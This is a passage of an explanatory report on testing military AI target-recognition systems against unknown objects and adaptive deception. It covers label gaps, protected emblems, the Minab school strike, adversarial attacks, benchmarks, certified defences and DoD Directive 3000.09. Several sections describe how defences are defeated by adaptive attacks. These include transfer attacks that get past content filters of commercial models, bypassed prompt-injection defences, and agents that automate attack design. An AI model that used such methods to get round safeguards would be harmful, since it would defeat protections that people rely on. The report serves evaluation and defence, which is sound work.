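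The study also identifies a flaw in earlier benchmarks, which calculated AUROC only from the boxes that a detector drew. In one combination of detector and dataset, the detector drew no box in 59% of the pictures, so the score came from the other 41%. Suppose a detector misses 90 of 100 water tankers, draws boxes around the other ten, and gives all ten a lower familiarity score than any listed vehicle. Its AUROC is 100%, although it found only a tenth of the tankers. Montoya and colleagues recommend also reporting unknown recall, which is the share of unknown objects that the system finds and marks as unknown. They note that a lower detection threshold might raise unknown recall by giving the system more boxes to examine, but would also cause more false alarms.

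Li and Shelhamer provide more recent numbers on the trade-off between handling known and unknown objects. They studied methods that let a classifier adapt during use to pictures degraded by noise, blur or bad weather. The known pictures belonged to ten classes of animals and vehicles, and the unknown ones showed house numbers. The table gives the accuracy on known classes under two thresholds, one chosen for those classes alone and the other for the best average over known and unknown pictures.

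| Method | Known classes: threshold for them alone | Known classes: balanced threshold | House numbers rejected: balanced threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoTTA | 86% | 73% | 44% |
| Tent | 85% | 70% | 60% |
| OSTTA | 85% | 69% | 65% |
| UniEnt+ | 84% | 65% | 90% |

UniEnt+ rejected nine out of ten house numbers, but its accuracy on known classes fell by 19 points. When its threshold was loose enough to keep 95% of the pictures from known classes, it also accepted 61% of the house numbers. House numbers look nothing like horses or ships, so this should have been an easy case. Li and Shelhamer also had unknown pictures available when they chose the balanced threshold. An army could not have such pictures of a vehicle it has never seen.

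Adapting a classifier to degraded images sometimes made it worse at detecting unknown objects. Without adaptation, the classifier had an accuracy of 82% on known classes and an AUROC of 78% for separating known from unknown objects. Tent, an adaptation method, raised the accuracy to 85% but lowered the AUROC to 70%. With sigmoid outputs instead of softmax, Tent kept the 85% accuracy and reached an AUROC of 83%. Developers who adapt a classifier to fog or snow should therefore retest it on unknown objects, even if its results on known classes have improved.

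### When can a system learn to reject the unfamiliar?

More training pictures may not solve this problem. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when they could. By their definition, a system can learn to detect unfamiliar data if its expected test error approaches the best that its family of models can achieve as the number of training pictures, n, grows:

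Expected test error after n pictures − lowest achievable test error ≤ ε(n)

Here ε(n) is a bound that shrinks to zero. The training pictures show only known classes, while the test also includes unknown objects. One training method must work for every kind of unknown object the problem allows. Fang and colleagues proved that if the problem allows unknown objects of any kind, no method can do this, except with families of models too simple to be of interest.

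Suppose half the vehicles in a test are launchers, and one launcher in ten has a tarpaulin over its back. In the first area, no unlisted vehicle looks like a covered launcher. The recogniser should accept that appearance, because rejecting it would misclassify 5% of all vehicles without preventing any errors. In the second area, the other half of the vehicles are unlisted water tankers that look exactly like covered launchers. Accepting the appearance there would misclassify 50% of all vehicles, while rejecting it would misclassify only 5%. The training pictures of launchers are the same in both cases, so no number of them could show the developers which rule to use.

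The example depends on known and unknown objects that look alike, as with a perfect decoy. But Fang and colleagues also proved that, for common neural networks of a fixed size and an infinite range of inputs, learning to tell known from unknown objects can be impossible even if the two never look alike. The training pictures do not show what the unknown objects will look like, and such a network cannot mark every gap between those pictures as unknown.

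Fang and colleagues found that a system can learn to reject unknown objects that never look like known ones, if the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is flexible enough. One way is to reject every input that did not appear in training, since a large enough training set will contain nearly every input that a known object can produce. The number of possible digital pictures is finite, but there are 256^10,000 possible grey pictures of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades, so this result has no practical use for an army. Fang and colleagues also found that learning is possible under certain restrictions on the data.

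The result means that a high score on one set of unknown objects supports a claim about other unknown objects only if the tester assumes something about what those others look like. A tester who used only aircraft and farm animals as unknown objects would need a strong assumption to extend the claim to water tankers.

### Finding the gaps in the list

Developers can simulate a missing label by withholding a whole class from the training data, as Safaei's and Xiao's teams did. Testers can hold back one decoy design at a time in the same way. The choice of class determines how much the unknown object resembles those in the training data, so withholding lorries tests the system on a more familiar kind of object than withholding ground robots does.

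Developers can easily fail to withhold a class completely. If they delete the label "water tanker" but leave the tankers in the training pictures, the detector learns to ignore them, and the test no longer shows how it handles an unfamiliar object. A pretrained model may also have been trained on thousands of tankers before the developers received it. And if the developers use the withheld class to set the rejection threshold, it is no longer unknown. Xiao and colleagues left one rival method out of their comparison because it needed labelled examples of unknown objects. An army that buys a finished recogniser cannot retrain it, so it has to ask the supplier what the training data contained and look for test objects that were not in it.

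Withholding a label shows how a system responds to an object it has no label for, but not which labels it lacks. To find the missing labels, testers can compare the system's label list with what the area of operations contains. They ask people who have not seen the list to name every kind of vehicle in recent footage of the area.

Suppose these people name 2,000 vehicles, of which 1,860 belong to a listed class. The list covers 93% of the traffic. The other 140 are 70 water tankers, 40 tractors, 18 ambulances and 12 vehicles of kinds that appeared only once. Those last 12 are useful for estimating what the audit itself has missed. According to a statistical rule called the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next vehicle belongs to a kind nobody has yet seen is roughly:

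Kinds seen exactly once / vehicles examined = 12 / 2,000 = 0.6%

If 5,000 vehicles a day pass under the drones, about 30 will be of a kind that is not even on the auditors' list. The estimate assumes that the footage is a fair sample of future traffic. That assumption fails if the harvest begins, refugees arrive or the opponent brings out a vehicle it has kept hidden indoors.

Coverage also doesn't measure how serious each gap is. The 18 ambulances are less than 1% of the traffic, but labelling them as launchers is a far more serious fault than ignoring tractors. Testers should rank the gaps by what would happen if the system gave each kind of vehicle its most likely wrong label. Developers can then collect pictures for the worst gaps first, or add a broad class such as "other civilian vehicle".

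The labels on the test pictures need the same check. When Montoya and colleagues inspected the established benchmark for unknown objects, they found people, some of them unlabeled, in pictures that were supposed to contain no known classes. A detector that correctly found a person in such a picture was penalized. Dining tables caused a similar problem, because the spoons, glasses and food were labeled but the table was not. The researchers removed such pictures by hand.

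A military test can hide an omission completely if the labellers work from the recogniser's own list of labels. If that list has no label for a water tanker, they may leave the tanker unlabelled. The test then scores a recogniser as correct if it ignores the tanker, but counts a false alarm if it correctly answers "unknown". If the labellers call the tanker a "military lorry" because that is the closest option, the test scores a recogniser as correct for making the same mistake.

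### Tests for protected emblems

Some missing labels also matter for legal reasons. The Geneva Conventions and their protocols protect people and objects that bear the red cross, red crescent or red crystal. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored*, published in April 2026, argues that the US Defense Department does not specifically require targeting software to recognise aid workers and has no clear standard for measuring whether it does. It treats this as a failure to take feasible precautions.

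It proposes that the Pentagon's testing office run pass/fail tests in which the software must not recommend a strike when a protected emblem is present. Before deployment, the commander responsible for a region would have to confirm that testers had validated the system for local aid organisations and civilian conditions. The International Committee of the Red Cross would set up a working group on training data and standards.

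The article's claim about current systems is weaker than its proposal. It says that emblems and humanitarian logos "appear to be absent from training sets" or count as background noise. It infers this from the kind of data armies collect, which mostly shows combat and lawful targets, and does not cite an inspection of any training set. Its discussion of two strikes on cars, in Kabul in 2021 and southern Lebanon in 2023, is also speculative. People had loaded water jugs into both cars, and the article suggests that software trained to spot car bombs may have flagged them, but says that outsiders cannot know how the targets were chosen.

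An emblem test would be worth running even if the inference is wrong, because it measures what the system does with an ambulance, regardless of what its training set contained. Software that never recommends a strike would pass, so testers should also report how many launchers it finds. They should test the same vehicle with and without its emblem, because the software may recognise an ambulance by its shape and ignore the cross. The trial should include emblems that are dirty, partly hidden or painted only on the sides, where a drone overhead cannot see them. A thermal camera may not show a painted cross at all.

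Just Security acknowledges that aid workers are hard to separate from soldiers even with better training data. Aid workers travel in convoys, sometimes in armoured vehicles, keep supplies in guarded compounds and use radios heavily. Many display their organisation's logo instead of a protected emblem. A system could therefore pass a test on recognising red crosses and still nominate a food convoy as a target.

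The article describes recognising emblems as an achievable first step. An opponent could paint a red cross on a launcher, or poison the training data to provoke a strike that brings public condemnation. But according to the article, an enemy's crimes do not permit indiscriminate attacks or cancel the duty to protect civilians.

That answers the legal objection but leaves a design problem. If the software removes every marked vehicle from the screen, a crew willing to commit perfidy can hide a launcher by painting a false emblem on it. If the software keeps the vehicle on the screen, withholds the recommendation and alerts an analyst, the emblem gains the crew some time but the analyst can still see the launcher. The proposed pass/fail rule covers only the recommendation, so testers should also check what the analyst sees and include a few launchers with false emblems in the trial.

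### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war in Iran, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). UN and Iranian officials gave a toll of at least 168 (Livingstone, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, 2026).

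The strike has become a leading example in the debate about AI targeting, but the reporting on it describes an outdated record, not a recogniser that misread a picture of the school or any deception by Iran. The building was once inside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Livingstone cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, in which a wall separating the building from the compound appears between 2013 and 2016.

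The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. It reports that an American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry. A report on the Chinese news site Ifeng, which relays American coverage, adds that commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch.

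American responsibility is well supported. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March that a preliminary Pentagon investigation had found the United States at fault and pointed to old targeting data. But in September, The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026) reported that the US military had still not formally acknowledged responsibility.

AI's role is less clear. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System to identify priority targets in the campaign. Only unnamed sources have described what Maven did with this site. People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven recommended it for attack, and that some staff at US Central Command trusted the system's recommendations too much. Some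 had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Ifeng's coverage. A spokesperson for Palantir, which built the platform, replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in it.

Others blame people, as Semafor's sources did in March in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. In October David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a person had made the final decision. Bloomberg's account doesn't contradict this, because it describes software that informed a human decision and does not claim that Maven ordered the attack. The two sides differ mainly over how to divide blame between a system that passes on a false record and the people who accept it. The Pentagon's findings might settle some of this, but EconoTimes reported on 23 October that they remained unpublished.

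Adding "school" to a recogniser's labels could have helped only if someone had run the recogniser on a recent picture of the site and compared the result with the database record. To test that step, testers can add entries for buildings whose use is known to have changed to a copy of the target database, then count how many the software or the staff catch before the entries reach a target list. Central Command has since expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World, and the same test could show how many outdated records the new checks let through.

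## What can a test prove when the adversary's methods are unknown?

Testers can withhold a decoy design, a class of vehicle or a correction to a database, but an opponent may still use something nobody thought to withhold. Passing a test supports an upper limit on the system's failure rate against methods like those tested. Testers can collect useful evidence about other methods, but they cannot use it to calculate a failure rate.

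### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose a recogniser finds a camouflaged launcher in all of 300 trials. Its failure rate may still be above zero, because even a system that fails once in 1,000 trials has a 74% chance of getting through 300 without a failure. If the failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

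Upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

If the recogniser completes 300 trials without a failure, the testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 0.99%, or about one in 100. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 failure-free trials, and 20 failure-free flights can show only that the rate is below 14%. A single failure in the 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%. If the developers then retrain the model to correct the fault, the earlier trials don't apply to the new model, and strictly the count starts again.

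The trials also have to be independent, and video frames from the same pass are not. If the 300 results are frames from only 30 passes, the bound may be as high as 9.5%.

The more serious limit is that the bound applies only to encounters like the ones in the trials. Suppose that in 30% of real encounters the opponent uses a new method, which succeeds 60% of the time. The overall bound becomes:

0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 60% = 18.7%

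Ten times as many trials of the old kind would cut the first term to almost nothing and leave the total at 18.1%. The testers can't calculate the second term in advance because the trials contain no information about the 30% or the 60%.

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Its reasons include how sensitive the models are to small changes in input and how quickly developers change the systems. It adds that these factors make it hard to generalise from particular tests.

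### An opponent who chooses

A recogniser's average result over many snowy days is a fair guide to how it will perform on the next one, because snowfall doesn't depend on the recogniser's weaknesses. The average is a less reliable guide against an opponent, who can look for the system's weakest point and attack it every time.

Suppose four designs of cover fool a recogniser 2%, 3%, 5% and 50% of the time. A trial that uses them equally gives a failure rate of 15%. An opponent who has tried all four on a similar model will use only the fourth, which raises the failure rate to 50%. The 30% in the earlier calculation could rise in the same way, because more crews will adopt the new method once the opponent sees that it works. If they all do, the failure rate will be 60%.

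Researchers measure performance against such an opponent by fixing a set of permitted changes, S, and counting a picture as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every one of them:

Worst-case accuracy = average over pictures of min { correct(x′), for every x′ in S(x) }

Here x is the original picture, S(x) contains every permitted altered version of it, and correct(x′) is 1 if the model classifies x′ correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Testers can't try every version, so they search for one that fails. A better search might find failures that theirs missed, so the accuracy they measure is an upper limit on the true worst-case accuracy.

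In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) used software to add two kinds of snow to pictures. Random snow had little effect on a classifier. When they calculated the brightness of each flake to cause an error, the flakes were fainter, but the classifier made confident mistakes. A recogniser that has passed a winter of field trials may therefore still be easy to fool with a light scatter of white marks.

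### Defences that passed their own tests

Research on protecting image classifiers shows how misleading a weak search for attacks can be. Typically, a team publishes a defence and reports that it withstands the usual attacks. Someone else then designs an adaptive attack, made to beat that particular defence. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that later analysis has shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective.

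In 2018 Athalye and colleagues identified a fault common to many defences against attackers with full access to a model. Such attackers rely on the model's gradient, which measures how each pixel affects the output. The defences disrupted the gradient, for example by adding a step with no usable gradient, but did little to make the model itself more reliable. Attackers could replace that step with a smooth approximation and continue the attack. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues defeated thirteen defences in a single study.

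Newer defences still lose accuracy when the attacker knows about them. The table shows accuracy under attack, the share of all test pictures that the model still classifies correctly.

| Defence | Attacker ignores the defence | Attacker adapts to it |
|---|---|---|
| Compressing the picture | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Adding random noise | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| AAA-sine: distorting the scores the attacker sees | 61.7% | 41.5% |
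| BaP: using a planted backdoor to detect attacks | 39.6% | 27.2% |

The first two results come from *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which tested AI agents on pictures of about 60 web-shop pages. With so few pages, the exact figures are uncertain, but the drops are too large to be due to chance. The third result comes from *Dashed Line Defense* (2026). AAA-sine's developers had presented it as robust to adaptive attacks, but an attack that simply reversed direction whenever it stopped making progress lowered accuracy by 20 points. The studies used different models and pictures, so the rows can't be used to rank the defences.

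BaP is the most encouraging case. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) reports that the same adaptive attack reduced an unprotected model's accuracy to 0.3%, so the defence still provided much of its protection. The study also shows how easily a tester can overrate a defence. When the researchers put more weight on evading detection, the attack caused fewer errors, and the protected model's accuracy rose to 34.7%. A tester who had tried only that version would have reported a figure 7.5 points too high.

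Larger models are still vulnerable. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used public models to compute small changes to pictures, then showed the pictures to commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, without access to their internals. In hundreds of attempts to disguise a person's identity or get past a content filter, they succeeded between 22% and 100% of the time across six models, using techniques more than ten years old. They changed the image files directly, which a launcher crew cannot do to a drone's picture, so their result is stronger evidence about how attacks transfer between models than about whether they would succeed in the field.

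Defences for language models have the same history. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) concludes that nobody should call a defence robust after testing it only on a fixed set of attacks. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that Nasr and colleagues bypassed 12 such defences.

Adversarial training has held up better. As the model learns, developers keep computing new attacks against it and training it on the results. This protects the model against the kind of attack they compute, but much less against other kinds.

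### What GARD left behind

DARPA set out to solve this problem in 2019 with its Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme. DARPA (2019) said that existing defences protected only against specific, pre-defined attacks. GARD aimed to develop defences against broad categories of attack, based on a theory of why models are vulnerable (DARPA, *GARD*).

DARPA does not seem to have published a conclusion on whether it achieved this. In March 2024, DARPA official Matt Turek said that GARD had "built state-of-the-art defenses" against physical attacks and added noise, and that some of the tools had gone to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (DefenseScoop, 2024). According to the budget documents, the programme was due to wind down that year. "State of the art" means better than the alternatives, and such a defence can still fail against an attack its designers never considered.

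In 2023, about four years into GARD, the National Academies found that researchers design defences to stop known attacks and that these "are not effective for novel attacks". They added that a model's ordinary performance often falls as its robustness improves, and that nobody understands this trade-off even on standard datasets. These findings are the closest thing to an independent assessment of GARD, but they cover the whole field and do not evaluate GARD's own defences.

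GARD's clearest legacy is a set of public testing tools, including a library of attacks and defences, a dataset for studying physical patches, and "test dummies", which are simple defences for researchers to practise on. According to DARPA (2021), GARD's testbed, Armory, lets researchers run a defence against known attacks and vary the scenario. This makes results repeatable, so developers can compare two defences fairly. But because the attacks are public, developers can prepare for them.

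### Withholding attacks from the developers

Kang and colleagues proposed scoring models on attacks that the developers had not used in training. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues later expanded the benchmark to 19 attacks, which include warping the picture and overlaying it with wood grain or coloured polygons. Eight of the attacks count towards the score, and developers may use the other eleven to tune their defences. The attacker has full access to the model.

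The table shows some of the expanded benchmark's results. The "familiar attack", a tiny change to every pixel, is the one most studies use. Two of the models had been trained against it.

| Model | No attack | Familiar attack | Average of eight withheld attacks | Worst of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% |
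| ConvNeXt-base, trained against the familiar attack | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% | 2.5% |
| ViT-base, trained against the familiar attack | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 8.1% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.2% |

A model's score on the familiar attack poorly predicts its scores on the withheld ones. ConvNeXt-base beats ConvNeXt-V2-large by 58 points on the familiar attack but by only 3 on the withheld attacks. DINOv2, which wasn't trained on any attack, scores highest on the withheld ones. Because the models differ in size and training data, we can't tell from the table what caused the differences in their scores.

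In a cleaner comparison from the original study, Kang and colleagues trained one kind of network against the familiar attack at different strengths. They used a scale on which 100 is roughly the score of a model trained against the attack being tested. When they made the training attack four times as strong, the score against that attack rose from 72 to 89, but the average against six others fell from 42 to 38. Past a certain point, training against a stronger attack made the model more specialised instead of more robust.

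Even the average over withheld attacks overstates robustness, because an opponent would use whichever attack works best. DINOv2 averages 27.7% but scores only 14.2% against the attack with computed snow. ConvNeXt-base falls from 22.3% to 2.5%. Testers should publish the worst result beside the average.

*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) also tries to get beyond average scores. Developers deliberately mislabel a few chosen training pictures, and auditors use these "canaries" as worst-case probes alongside the standard tests.

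Testers can apply Kang's design to a military recogniser. If they have ten methods of deception, they can show the developers six and withhold four. Withholding a whole family of methods, such as all those that change a vehicle's heat signature, makes a harder test than withholding one of six printed patterns.

As with objects that have no label, a good result on the four methods is evidence about an eleventh only if the eleventh resembles the first ten. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark gives no guarantee over every conceivable attack. Its attacks all change stored pictures, and none imitates a net, a decoy or a false radar echo.

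### How a test set wears out

A withheld attack no longer tests protection against unknown methods once developers train on it. Kang and colleagues therefore advise against training on the attacks used for scoring. Doing so can raise the score without improving protection against other attacks. The researchers compare the problem to online advertising, where advertisers alter the pixels in their adverts to get past blockers trained on earlier adverts.

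Developers can make a test less reliable by using it to choose between versions of a system, even if they never train on it. Suppose they make 20 versions of a recogniser, each of which would find 80% of disguised launchers over the long run, and score them all on the same 200 trials. Chance alone makes a typical score differ from 80% by about 3 points. If the versions make unrelated errors, the best of the 20 will score about 85%. The developers will choose that version and report 85%, although it is no better than the rest.

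Feedback has a similar effect. If testers report that the recogniser failed on the seventh cover, the developers will look for pictures of covers like it.

Testers can limit the damage by sealing part of the test set, using it once for the final decision, and then handing it to the developers as training data. They then need new methods for the next round, which is expensive, and scores from different rounds are no longer comparable. Testers can restore the comparison by running the old version of the recogniser on the new test. If the old version scored 85% last year and scores 60% on this year's test, a new version that scores 70% on this year's test is an improvement, even though its score is lower than last year's.

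### What a certified patch defence guarantees

Some defences come with a mathematical proof. The National Academies cite work by Salman and colleagues on certified patch defences, which guarantee that an image classifier will withstand any change inside one connected region of limited size. No test can provide this guarantee, because it covers patterns that nobody has invented yet.

In one version of the method, the classifier never sees the whole picture. It looks at one narrow vertical strip at a time, each strip votes for a class, and the class with the most votes wins. Suppose the picture is 224 pixels wide, and there are 224 overlapping strips, each 19 pixels wide. A patch 32 pixels wide can touch at most 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 of them. Each strip it touches can at worst take one vote from the leading class and give it to the runner-up, so the answer cannot change if:

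Votes for the leading class − votes for the runner-up > 2 × 50

If "launcher" has 170 votes and "lorry" has 54, the lead is 116 and the answer is safe, because even if the patch switches 50 votes to "lorry", "launcher" still wins by 120 to 104. If the votes are 150 to 74, the classifier still answers "launcher", but the lead is only 76 and the proof doesn't apply, so a patch might or might not succeed.

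The guarantee is narrow. It holds only for patches up to a fixed size in pixels, and a patch takes up more pixels as the drone gets closer. A print that is 20 pixels wide at 300 metres is 60 pixels wide at 100 metres, so a diving drone can leave the guaranteed range on its way down. The guarantee also covers only one patch, and a crew could use two or hang a net over the whole vehicle. It means only that a patch will not change the classifier's answer, even if the classifier already mistakes the launcher for a lorry. The proof also does not extend to a detector, which has to find the launcher in a wide scene as well as classify it.

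The National Academies list two drawbacks, lower accuracy on ordinary pictures and slower processing, and report that Salman and colleagues reduced both by using vision transformers. Testers also have to allow for differences between scenes, because the proof removes only the uncertainty about the pattern. The share of pictures on which the lead is large enough is a test result, and it can change with the scene. If 60% of launcher pictures pass in a trial in open desert, the share may be much lower in a wood where branches cover half the vehicle.

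### Marines in a cardboard box

People who are free to beat a system by any means aren't limited to a benchmark's list of attacks or a proof's definition of a patch. The best-known example comes from Squad X, a DARPA programme to give infantry squads better awareness of their surroundings. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* describes how a squad of US Marines spent six days walking around in front of a detector to give it training data. On the seventh day, they tried to touch the robot carrying the detector without being noticed. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him as he walked.

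The story comes from a single source, *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) by Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on military AI. The book quotes Phil Root of DARPA, who was in a good position to know because he managed Squad X (DARPA, 2018). The later reports all derive from the book, so they don't corroborate the story. They are also imprecise about some details. The "security camera" in the headline was a robot in Root's account, and it stood in the middle of a roundabout, according to the book as quoted in HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick*.

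The published accounts leave out most of what a tester would want to know. They explain how five of the eight Marines got through, but not how the other three did. They give no date, detection threshold or false-alarm rate. They also don't report whether, on the seventh day, the detector could still find a Marine who walked normally. Without that control, it is possible, though unlikely, that the detector was not working well.

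The bound for clean trials also applies when the detector fails every trial. With no detections in eight independent attempts, the detection rate against such tricks was probably below 31%. The Marines who went in pairs were not independent, so the real limit is higher. The account gives no basis for estimating the detection rate for people in general, or for current detectors. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not show what AI could do in 2023.

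An anecdote can still refute a general claim. If the developers had said that nobody could approach the robot unseen, a single pair of Marines in a box would have proved them wrong. The anecdote also shows that people without any access to a model's internals can beat it by simple means. But the Marines had spent six days learning exactly what the detector was learning, an advantage many opponents would lack.

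Armies can make such exercises more informative by recording the controls, the hours and the failed attempts, and by choosing a team that doesn't work for the developer. Two teams that don't share notes are better than one. Suppose the first finds 12 ways to fool a recogniser, the second finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second team has rediscovered half of the first team's list, which suggests that it finds about half of all the faults there are. The total would then be:

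12 × 10 / 6 = 20

The teams have found 16 different faults, so by this estimate about 4 remain. That is probably too low, because some faults are easier to find than others and people with similar training tend to look in the same places. The estimate also covers only the kinds of fault that such teams could find. But a small overlap between the lists is a clear warning that many faults remain. If the two lists had only one fault in common, the same formula would give a total of 120 faults.

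### Automated search for new attacks

Designing an adaptive attack used to take an expert days or weeks, so most defences never faced one. AI agents are changing this. Carlini and colleagues gave agents the paper and code for each of many defences and asked them to produce images that would defeat it. One agent succeeded 75% of the time on 24 textbook-style defences, which came from the same Google course as GARD's test dummies. On 51 implementations from real research, it succeeded 13% of the time, and the best agent succeeded 21% of the time. Untidy research code probably added to the difficulty, since Carlini's team could not get most of the published code to run.

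Those figures date from March 2025 and are best treated as a minimum. A year later, *Claudini* (2026) reported that agents had invented algorithms for attacking language models, and that these beat more than 30 published ones. According to DARPA's slides for SABER's bidders, the goal is an autonomous tool that recommends which techniques to try on a given system.

The main benefit for testers is that they can devise new attacks for each version of a recogniser instead of replaying old ones. But an opponent can use the same agents, so a defence tested only by human experts on a small budget is less reassuring than it used to be.

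An automated search also tests only the kinds of changes its designers allow. A program that adjusts pixel colours cannot discover that a cardboard box fools the recogniser, although one that places objects in a simulated scene might. If the program finds an attack, testers can check whether it works in the field. Finding none may reflect the program's limits as well as the recogniser's strength, much as a failed search for a hidden trigger does not prove that a model has none.

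### Does such testing give false confidence?

Critics can point to a long record of defences that looked strong until someone studied them. A commander who hears that a recogniser "withstood 97% of attacks" may trust it more than if nobody had tested it, but the figure doesn't measure how it will perform against the next attack. Speaking about autonomous weapons in general, Scharre told 80,000 Hours that even if they seem to work well in testing, "we don't know what the enemy is going to do."

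Defenders of testing reply that it finds easily exploited faults, ranks competing systems and makes attacks harder. The first argument is the strongest, because a failure in a test shows a real weakness whatever the opponent does next, and opponents are likely to try simple tricks first. If a net or a cardboard box defeats a recogniser, the army should learn this on its own range. A bad score is therefore more informative than a good one. ResNet-50 scored 1.6% on the withheld attacks, which is reason enough to reject it for use against an opponent. DINOv2's higher score of 27.7% is not a reason to accept it.

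Rankings of the models are less reliable. ConvNeXt-base came first of the five models on the familiar attack but third on average across the withheld attacks, and another set of attacks might change the order again. A ranking deserves some trust if it stays the same when testers drop any one family of attacks from the score.

How much testing hinders an attacker depends on whether the attacker can try again after failing. BaP reduced an online attacker's success rate from nearly 100% of pictures to 73%. Someone who can retry freely then needs about 1.4 attempts per success instead of one, which is hardly an obstacle. A launcher crew whose cover fails may not survive to try again. For that crew, a fix that cuts a cover's success rate from 90% to 50% raises the risk of discovery on each pass from 10% to 50%, which might be enough to keep the launcher in its shed.

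The gain lasts only until the opponent finds another method, so the results should also include how long that takes. RAND draws a similar lesson from the history of electronic warfare, where the advantage went to the side that was quickest to notice that an opponent had beaten its equipment and to replace it.

False confidence comes mostly from reporting that a system passed without stating the test conditions. A commander told only that a system is "97% robust" has to guess what it was tested against. A more useful report would state that two independent teams spent 400 hours trying to hide a launcher from the drone, with no access to the model and using covers that cost less than $5,000. It would add that the teams found three ways to hide the launcher and that the developers have so far corrected two of these weaknesses.

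## What rules require these tests, and what safeguards remain after a system passes?

The main American rule on autonomous weapons requires tests against an opponent who adapts, but it does not specify how many teams, hours or trials are enough. It may not apply to software that only recommends targets. After a system passes, its users still need safeguards against faults that testers missed. The most dependable safeguards work even when the recogniser is wrong. Human review can be one of these if the reviewer has information that the deception hasn't affected.

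### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, replaced a version from 2012. It requires tests that give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Its definition of failure includes failures caused by jamming, spoofing and decoys. It also requires the armed services to design AI that can withstand adversarial attacks.

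These are real obligations, but they leave a lot to judgement. "Realistic and practicable" allows testers to leave out attacks that no opponent could carry out, so the result depends on the threat model. The directive does not put a number on "sufficient confidence". It makes a senior official responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but does not set any. A programme's managers could therefore argue that they had met the standard after 20 clean flights or after 3,000.

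The directive is also stricter about some errors than others. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives. A strike on a timber lorry is an unintended engagement, whereas missing a launcher hidden under a net matters only as a setback to the mission.

The testing rules cover autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human input once someone has activated it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. A model of tank does not count as a specific group, so a drone sent to attack any tank of that model is autonomous.

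| System | Do the testing rules apply? | Is a senior review required? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that finds and attacks any launcher of a given model | Yes | Yes |
| Missile that homes in on a launcher chosen by an operator | Yes | No |
| Supervised gun that defends a crewed ship against incoming missiles | Yes | No |
| Unarmed reconnaissance drone | No | No |
| Software that only recommends targets | Disputed | No, unless it is part of an autonomous weapon |

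The senior review requires three senior officials to approve the weapon before formal development and again before use. They check, among other things, that the tests took possible enemy action into account. An approved weapon needs a new review if there is a substantial change in its algorithms, targets, surroundings or the countermeasures it is expected to face. An opponent's new family of decoys could therefore trigger a review even if the software has not changed. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in urgent cases, but the waiver clause does not cover the testing rules.

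### Did the directive change in 2026?

In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) reported that the directive was last updated in January 2023. On 5 June, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle.

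The update was due by 3 September. Just Security described it as pending in late July, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it since. The requirements above come from the 2023 text, which may no longer be in force.

The memorandum could strengthen or weaken testing. It calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of unnecessary barriers to deployment, but it also defines robustness as maintaining performance outside the intended operating conditions, a demanding standard for a recogniser. It ordered officials to submit standard test methods within 120 days, though they need to publish them only "where appropriate". It also asked for plans for an AI test range if money is available.

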